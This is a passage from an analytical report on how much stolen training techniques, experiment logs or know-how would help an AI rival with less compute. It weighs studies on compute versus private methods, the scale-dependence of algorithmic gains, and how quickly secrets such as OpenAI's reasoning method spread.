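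This is strong evidence that know-how about older models quickly becomes cheap to acquire, but weaker evidence about the frontier. The estimates assume skilled people with good documentation, and Hugging Face itself calls training a discipline that teams learn by doing. SmolLM3 used 384 chips, while frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands. Lambert also says compute is still the largest factor in success, which supports the third answer more than the other two.

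Marin gives some idea of how fast a team can improve. In spring 2026, less than a year after its trouble with the 32-billion-parameter model, the team publicly predicted the final loss of a new run before launching it, and then did slightly better than predicted (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Predicting the loss that closely takes a good understanding of one's own methods. But the new run used only about a twelfth of the earlier run's compute, so it didn't test whether the team could avoid trouble at a larger scale.

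Much of this depends on whether training runs fail in a handful of ways, so that a lab that has learned them all can expect smooth runs, or whether each new scale brings new faults. Patel raised this question with a practitioner, who expected new faults to keep appearing. One example, which Patel heard second-hand, was a bug in the original GPT-4 run. The software added up many small numbers in a 16-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 2,048. In that format, 2,048 plus 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding up ten thousand ones, one at a time, gives 2,048. An engineer who knew about this bug could avoid it easily, but knowing about it wouldn't help much with the next one.

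If the practitioner is right, written know-how will always stop short of the largest training run. This does more to keep a thief from overtaking the leader than from catching up. A thief trying to match last year's model would be training at a scale the leader had already reached, and could read about many of the faults it was likely to meet in the leader's stolen logs, at least if it used similar chips and software. To go further, the thief's own people would have to find faults that nobody had yet recorded.

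## How much of model performance comes from private technique

A company with better private methods should get better models than its rivals from the same amount of compute, so outsiders can look for that difference without knowing the methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for it in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some companies get far more out of their compute than others, but that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That estimate is less certain than it looks, mostly because outsiders don't know how much compute the best models used.

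### How the study works

The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. It fits this equation:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

On the left, yᵢ is the score of model i, and the whole expression is the log-odds of that score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% has log-odds of about 1.4. On the right:

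- β₀ is a constant that sets the overall level.
- cᵢ is the compute used to train the model, and β is how much the log-odds rise when compute goes up tenfold.
- δₜ is the period effect. It is the same for all models released in the same period of nine to twelve months, so it picks up progress that the whole field shares.
- νⱼ is the developer effect, the same for all of a company's models. This is the "secret sauce."
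- εᵢ is whatever remains, which is specific to one model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. If a company's models have log-odds 0.79 higher than their compute and release date would predict, they perform as well as if the company had used ten times the compute. In general, a developer effect of ν is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β), so an effect of 0.24 is equivalent to doubling compute and an effect of 1.58 to multiplying it by 100. These factors are compute-equivalent gains, inferred from finished models rather than from experiments.

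### Which companies get the most from their compute

The table gives compute factors relative to small developers, calculated from the study's coefficients. The ranges are rough calculations from its standard errors, with β held at 0.79.

| Developer | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
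| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI (Elon Musk's company) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01-AI (a Chinese company) | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |

OpenAI's factor of 10 is the bottom of the range that Aschenbrenner predicted for American secrets. But the estimate for OpenAI ranges from a fifth to 550, so the study doesn't establish whether OpenAI was more efficient than a small developer, let alone Anthropic.

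Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest, though neither had the best models. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that researchers usually count the compute that trained the small model but not the large model's compute. Some of Microsoft's factor of 60 therefore probably comes from the larger models' compute. Microsoft also described the approach in published papers, so it wasn't much of a secret.

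Mertens and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to split the variation in scores among the terms of the equation. This method averages each term's contribution over every possible order of adding the terms. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. Company effects explain 14 to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3 to 10%. Much of the rest is specific to individual models. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as a model at the 10th.

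### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Shared progress over the period amounted to a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 a year, close to RAND's threefold figure. Compute at the frontier grew far more. By the study's figures, training compute rose about 5,000-fold from the best model of its first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best model of its last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the corrected score rose from 30% to 85%.

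From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew 5,000-fold, which is 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase added 0.79, so compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire improvement. Shared progress added 0.7, and the change of company from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model and Llama 2 was efficient for a Meta model.

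The headline figure of 80 to 90% comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's whole score instead of the difference between two models' scores. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the baseline, since a logarithmic scale has no natural starting point. A baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP gives both percentages, while a baseline of 10²² FLOP would give about 52% and 81%.

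Technique matters much more below the frontier. The study also tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute required fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the fall is about 8,000-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly, by 16- to 60-fold a year.

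Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute's share at the frontier fell from 75% to 73%, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. The spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Company effects also mattered somewhat more, possibly because some developers had worked specifically on mathematics.

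### What the results do to the three answers

Compute is the best-supported explanation for frontier leads. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute. By their estimates, a thief who stole a 10-fold improvement in methods would gain a lot, but far less than the 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier.

Companies differ consistently, which gives some support to the view that leads rest on a few ideas. But the developer effect in the regression combines secrets with data, teacher models and engineering skill, so it could be the same for a lab with two clever tricks in a memo and a lab with 200 people who are good at debugging. Epoch AI argues that much of the progress people credit to algorithms may come from better data, which would be harder to pass on in a conversation.

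The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from one company is perhaps the best evidence for know-how. Teams there presumably have access to many of the same methods, so having the methods may not be enough. But the spread could have other explanations. A model specialised for programming can do badly on a general exam, and any error in a model's estimated compute also distorts its model effect.

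The study assumes that a company's advantage stays constant over two and a half years. If OpenAI had found a valuable trick in 2024, the regression would have attributed part of the benefit to all of OpenAI's models and the rest to individual models. Company effects could therefore understate the contribution of private technique, even though they also include things that aren't secret.

### How much compute did the models really use?

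Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. This works for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study counts all 671 billion and gets about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifteenth as much. The study's factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek, the lowest of any major developer, is therefore probably too low.

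OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size. For closed models like this, the study relies on estimates by Alan D. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai. Thompson (2026) explains that when he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, the real number could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 trillion. He estimates sizes partly from benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, so using his estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores is partly circular.

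The study estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. A third Epoch AI estimate is lower still, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but like the study's estimate, it comes from benchmark scores.

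The estimate of β is also a problem, because it fell from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models. Bigger models may really gain less from extra compute on this test, or errors in the compute estimates may be hiding some of the gain. The table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would be due to compute under different assumptions. It is only a rough check, because correcting the compute figures would also change β.

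| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Share explained if β = 0.79 | Share explained if β = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (the study) | 115% | 70% |
| 5.6 × 10²⁶ (chips, high estimate) | 90% | 50% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ (chips, low estimate) | 70% | 40% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (benchmarks) | 60% | 35% |

Compute might explain all of the improvement or only about a third of it. Any remainder would include methods that everyone shared, so private technique would account for at most part of it.

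Mertens and colleagues anticipated this worry and reran the analysis without Thompson's estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best late model, and compute explains 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 rise in log-odds. (The paper gives the total rise as 2.5, which matches neither the difference between the two scores nor the sum of the components.) But this check depends on the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. With 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, compute explains only about 0.55, or 30% of the rise.

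### Comparing rivals at the same time

Even with perfect data, comparing Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 would mostly show why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023. Someone worried about theft wants to know why one company is ahead of another at a given time.

GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 came out about two months apart and scored 85% and 73% on the same exam. Closing that gap would take roughly 8 times the compute if β is 0.79, and about 30 times if β is 0.47. Epoch AI's chip estimate for GPT-4.5, compared with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, implies that OpenAI used 30 to 140 times as much compute. Extra compute was therefore enough to explain OpenAI's lead on this exam, and DeepSeek may have had the more efficient methods. This is one pair of models and one exam, but it shows little sign of a large secret advantage for OpenAI.

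In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If he is right, Anthropic had an advantage in coding that OpenAI couldn't make up for with a bigger training run, though it could equally have been better data or a better algorithm.

### The reasoning models the study left out

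Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's first, o1, because their data doesn't cover the compute such models use while answering. Including these models leaves the split of variation unchanged but makes progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute. Their exclusion is a serious gap because reasoning is the clearest recent case of a private technique that greatly improved performance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on several science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more pretraining compute.

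OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, five months after the study's data ends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks despite using less training compute. In Epoch AI's example, which uses made-up but plausible costs, the new methods could match the performance of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training while spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training.

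OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the importance of technique than it first appears. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regression on the compute of the final training run leaves out the compute used for experiments. If a lab finds its best methods by running thousands of expensive experiments, some of what looks like the effect of private technique is due to that earlier compute.

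A regression can also make the opposite mistake, crediting compute with gains that needed a new method as well. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this can happen because most measured algorithmic gains depend on scale. Mertens and colleagues tested whether β had grown over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, which would be a meaningful change, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

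Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give technique a much larger role. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, included reasoning models, and found that the frontier rose 0.55 points a year. To separate compute from methods, they measured how much extra compute helped within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. They estimate that better methods and data would have raised capabilities by about 0.3 points a year with no extra compute, more than half the total. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the estimate doesn't separate private methods from public ones.

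Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that project, still thinks compute matters most for competition between companies. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, he argues that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. The leaders can copy good ideas too, and they can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. He allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might be an exception, though that one came from OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

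## What a stolen technique is worth to a rival with less compute

How much a rival gains from stealing one technique depends partly on how past progress was made. Stealing the next big idea could transform a rival if most progress came from a few such ideas, but a single theft would hardly matter if progress came from hundreds of small improvements.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular ideas and found that two accounted for most of what they could reconstruct.

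### Two large gains and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version (a method called ablation). They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and the usual rule for updating the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older rule. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers.

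Together, all the changes tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Other researchers estimate that the few methods that couldn't be tested properly, such as better data, add less than another factor of 10. The total gain is therefore less than 100-fold, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the individual savings, 7.9-fold instead of 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so someone testing it would overestimate the modern engine.

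A method can be worth less to a rival that steals it alone than to a company that combines it with other methods. Suppose (with invented numbers) that methods X and Y together make training 4 times as efficient, and that dropping either one divides that gain by 2.5. X then improves efficiency by a factor of 2.5 for a company that already has Y, but only by a factor of 1.6 (4 / 2.5) for a rival that steals X and lacks Y.

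### Why bigger runs gain more

Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more in larger runs. Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes. They compared the two using the gain function f(C), which here is the transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with compute C.

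They measured performance by loss, which they assumed could not fall below 1.9 on their data. To get within 3.4 of that floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves show why the advantage grows:

- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × T^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

T is the compute used to train the transformer, and C is the compute used to train the model it is compared with. When the two losses are equal, the transformer's gain, C / T, grows in proportion to T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in T therefore makes the gain about 2.4 times larger, so a lab with a tenth of the compute gets a gain about 40% as large from the same idea.

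The second big change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Under their rule, ten times the compute goes to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this change cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for a run that would have taken 1.3 × 10²² FLOP under the old rule, but by a factor of only about 2 for a run a tenth of that size.

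At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2023 level, the switch from LSTMs to transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 352, rebalancing by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360 times, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The historical estimate is 6.5 times larger than this total. The gap might be due to data, to small methods they didn't test, or to errors in either figure.

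The number 352 is an extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, an old model by 2025. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper extended its curves over five orders of magnitude, even though a method's dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The revised paper includes a check on this. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, though the same two changes still account for most of it. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large sizes than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

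Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the gains being concentrated, and on this evidence they were. Anyone could have passed on the Chinchilla result in a sentence, roughly "use a smaller model and more data." But the gains went mostly to whoever had the most compute, so a thief with less compute would have gained less than the victim. The study shows that a short idea can be worth a factor of hundreds in a big enough run, but Google and DeepMind published both ideas, so it gives no evidence that any company has a private idea that good.

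More recent gains look less concentrated. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Beren Millidge had argued much the same from experience in the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), writing that few purely algorithmic improvements had had a massive impact. His main examples were reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and mid-training (an extra stage between pretraining and post-training), and he thought both depended heavily on data.

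The effects of data and recipe were mostly independent in Patel and Han's experiments, so a stolen way of selecting data should work fairly well in a thief's own model. But they warn that their runs were too small to show the full benefit of many model improvements, some of which matter mainly because they keep large runs from failing. Data selection may instead help small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to waste on bad text.

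### The two labs after a theft

Suppose again that Lab A has 10 times Lab B's compute and a private method that makes its compute 3 times as effective, for a total advantage of 30 times. If Lab B steals the method and gets the full benefit, that advantage falls to 10 times. If the method only doubles the effectiveness of compute at Lab B's smaller scale, the advantage falls only to 15 times.

The table extends the example. Its last column shows how much sooner Lab B would reach Lab A's current level if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported.

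| Value of the method to Lab B | Gap after the theft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7.5 | about 6 months |
| 3 times | 10 | about 5 months |
| 2 times | 15 | about 3 months |
| 1.2 times | 25 | under a month |
| No gain | 30 | none |

If the method depended on scale as strongly as the transformer does, Lab B would be in the row for 1.2, because 3 / 2.4 is about 1.2. Lab B could be in the top row if the method works better in small runs than in large ones, as some ways of filtering data may.

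These gaps are measured in the old method's compute. To match Lab A after the theft, Lab B would need ten times its current chips, not 15 times, because the stolen method is worth the full 3 at Lab A's scale. Before the theft, it would have needed 30 times as many. If Lab B expects to buy more chips, the theft therefore helps it more than its first results would suggest.

The measured gain from a new method also depends on which old method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency appears to rise about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but under the paper's assumption of a constant factor of 2, it doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A rival that already uses a good transformer can't gain a factor of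 352 by stealing another one, because its gain depends on how much better the stolen method is than its current one.

Most private methods probably bring small gains. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds methods that make compute about 1.2 times as effective, sometimes finds one that makes it 2 times as effective, and occasionally one that makes it 10 times as effective. At the same pace of progress, these would save a thief less than a month, three months and ten months respectively, if they worked as well at the thief's scale. Stealing one method at random would therefore probably help little, and a thief would need to take many of them or know which one gave the tenfold gain.

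### Techniques that help small runs too

Some techniques are useful even at small scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known techniques by whether they depend on compute, and tested five of them in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where a number below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

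| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two techniques reduce the work or memory involved in comparing each word with the others. Sanderson and colleagues classed these two as compute-dependent and the other three as compute-independent. The first two did harm the smaller model, and they made little difference to the larger one. The other three combined gave the study's main result, a gain of 3.5 times, which supports its argument that restrictions on chips can't stop all progress.

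But the combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model, so "independent" may be the wrong word. Techniques like these might help a rival with less compute more than one with more. The evidence is limited, because Sanderson and colleagues tested only two model sizes, one about twice as large as the other, and stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps that full training takes. A technique that only speeds up early learning would look better in such a short test than in a finished model.

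Judging by the results for sparse attention, a lab that stole the technique and tried it on a 50-million-parameter model would conclude that it was useless or that its own engineers had made a mistake. The original developer could test it on a larger model. The thief might throw away a good method unless it also stole those test results.

A stolen technique may also be less useful on different chips. FlashAttention does the same calculations in an order that moves less data around the chip, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, but it cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. The speedup depends on how modern graphics chips arrange their memory. A thief with the same chips could use the code directly, while one with chips of a different design might have to rewrite it.

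Scale may matter even more for other recent methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture of experts that found larger gains than the factor of 2 in Gundlach's totals. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with compute. These estimates are too far apart to settle the size of the effect. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at scale, because a model has to get some answers right before training can reward them. A thief with a weak base model might therefore have the right training code but few correct answers to train on. No one has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

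### What a rival with few chips could invent

A stolen method is worth less to a rival that would soon have found it anyway. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the original researchers used in their reported experiments, and asked how many of the innovations would have fit under a strict compute cap.

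About half of the 36 techniques could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no calculation, mainly because they did the same mathematics faster, so researchers could check them without training whole models. Experiments for the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 100,000 times as much.

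Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. His figures make that plausible for inventing methods, but they are weaker evidence about finding out which methods work in large models, because he counted only the experiments in the first paper on each innovation and left out failed attempts and later tests at scale. He also couldn't include private methods. Research is also taking more compute, with the amount used for each innovation growing about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed more than a negligible amount.

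Josephson, who worked on the Sanderson study, puts much more weight on those later tests. He thinks the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that an experiment a leading lab considers small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

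The two positions are compatible if inventing a method takes little compute and proving its value takes a lot, as was roughly the case with the transformer. Proof that a method works is then especially valuable to steal. A lab with few chips may have a hundred promising ideas but be able to test only three of them properly. Learning from a leaked message that one of the hundred works at scale would help the lab more than another clever idea, although it would still need a large run to get the full benefit.

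A rival with few chips might also do better with different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may have favoured large runs because developers were scaling up. Under a long-term shortage of compute, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If so, some of the leader's secrets would be less useful to a rival with less compute.

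DeepSeek is the obvious example of success with less compute. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as a rough 11-fold gain in efficiency, though the two companies also used different data. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that analysts don't see training on American models' outputs as the only explanation for Chinese progress. However, DeepSeek's methods were not especially suited to small training runs, and mixture of experts, one of the most important, seems to work best in very large ones.

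### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho doubted that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because labs with more compute also copy. They read poorer labs' papers and hire their researchers. If two labs adopt the same improvement and gain equally from it, the tenfold gap in compute between them remains.

He also points out that copying takes time. Even if a lab understood a new method the day a rival's model came out, training a model with it might take three months. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, the leader's effective compute roughly doubles in that time. If the rival made no other progress in those months, a stolen method that doubled its effective compute would only offset the leader's growth.

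Ho cites an estimate from the economics of innovation as a rough guide to how much firms learn from each other. When other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. Ho admits that market value isn't directly comparable with compute, but he thinks an effect of this size is far too weak to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. He finds training on a stronger model's outputs more promising, because it might shrink the gap several-fold.

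Theft is more one-sided than ordinary copying. American companies can learn from DeepSeek because it publishes, but a spy takes methods without giving any back. Suppose Lab B has its own method, worth 1.5, that Lab A lacks. The original gap is then 30 / 1.5, or 20. If each lab copies the other perfectly, the gap falls to 10. If only Lab B copies, its methods are worth 4.5 and the gap falls to 30 / 4.5, or about 6.7. A lab that steals methods and also invents good ones can therefore get closer than the difference in chips would suggest, at least until the leader learns its methods. Even so, Lab B would need another method worth nearly 7 to draw level.

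Whether a gap of 7 or 10 matters depends on what the rival wants. Mertens and colleagues found that better technique helps most with smaller, cheaper models, so a rival that wants a useful model at low cost could gain a lot from theft even if it stayed far behind the leaders.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about developers with little compute. It models how they might catch up in the long run through progress shared across the field. If leading companies kept their innovations from spreading, catching up would take longer, but according to the paper it would still happen as long as shared progress didn't stop completely. Leaks would speed it up by turning private methods into shared ones. Because this claim is about the long run, it doesn't directly conflict with Ho's view of competition over the next few years.

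### Skipping failed experiments and buying chips later

The two-lab example leaves out a way that theft could help a rival with little compute more than one with plenty. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. A thief who learns what failed could use less compute for experiments and more for training.

Suppose two labs each use 70% of their compute for experiments and 30% to train the final model. Lab A has 10 units of compute and trains with 3, while Lab B has 1 unit and trains with 0.3. If stolen records of failed experiments let Lab B cut its experiments to 40% of its compute, it can train with 0.6 units. Suppose Lab B also steals a method that doubles effective compute at its scale and triples it at Lab A's. Lab B then trains with 1.2 units of effective compute and Lab A with 9, which is 7.5 times as much. If Lab B had stolen only the method, Lab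 A would have 15 times as much. In this example, the records are worth as much to Lab B as the method, because each doubles its effective training compute.

How much compute a thief could save is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so whatever they have learned from others hasn't removed the need to experiment. But they have presumably learned mostly from papers, public models and hiring. A leading lab's complete experiment logs might save them more, particularly if their models were similar in design to the lab's.

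A rival can also get more from a stolen method by waiting until it has more chips. Forethought describes a hypothetical method that gives a 3x gain when researchers find it and a 100x gain in much larger future runs. A rival that stole this method early could get little from it at first and a great deal a few years later, unless the leader had found something better by then. A rival with little compute should therefore prioritize methods whose gains grow with scale only if it expects its compute to grow quickly.

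China could put more compute behind one model without acquiring more chips, by pooling the ones it has. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that total is split among companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project is what counts, and that a country could catch up by concentrating its chips better than its rival. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China. A Chinese project with every Chinese chip would be close enough in scale to get almost the full value of the American companies' methods. This is an extreme assumption, because it would leave no chips for running other companies' models.

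It has recently become harder for Chinese developers to get more chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the American government and AI companies were clamping down on their access to chips and to the outputs of American models. Epoch AI had already judged that the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, though smuggling, renting chips through the cloud and better Chinese chips could all change that. American policy could change too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, considers both making deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls, and expects something in between.

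## How long a technical secret lasts

Stealing a method saves a rival only the time it would have needed to get that method some other way. A simple model converts that time into compute. Suppose that methods improve by a factor of g a year, that the leader finds every improvement first, and that rivals get each one T years later. The leader's methods then stay T years ahead, which gives it this advantage:

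private edge = g^T

At the threefold yearly rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, secrets that last six months give a 1.7-fold edge. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 10- to 100-fold edge would require secrets that last 2.1 to 4.2 years, so measuring how long real secrets last is one way to test his forecast.

The model overstates the leader's edge because it treats all progress as private. If half of each year's improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from published work, secrets that last 2.1 years give an edge of 3.2 instead of 10. A rival's own secrets reduce it further. But g may be higher than 3. If it were 60, secrets would need to last less than seven months to give an edge of 10. The 60-fold figure probably overstates progress in methods that a lab could keep to itself, though, because it is for matching a model that already exists, which developers can do partly by training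 on its outputs.

The formula also gives an average. The real edge at any moment is the combined gain from all methods still private, so one very good secret, like the one OpenAI had in 2024, can push it far above g^T for a while.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve some school-level maths problems. Outsiders already had clues about it. OpenAI had published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and had hired Noam Brown, who had built AI that beat professional poker players. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say both pointed to work on reasoning. Within days of the reports, Lambert guessed that Q* combined process rewards with a search through branching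 lines of thought.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model to use the method, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering. It also published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

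The release showed that the approach worked and kept working with more compute, which had probably been the hardest things to establish. OpenAI didn't explain how it rewarded the model, which algorithm it used, what data it needed or what it had tried without success, so rivals had to work those things out.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, with the weights and a paper on the method. In the paper's main experiment, DeepSeek trained its V3 base model without worked examples. It gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. The model's score on a hard American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, close to the 74% that OpenAI's model scored. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages,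 so for R1 itself DeepSeek started with thousands of worked examples and added further rounds of training.

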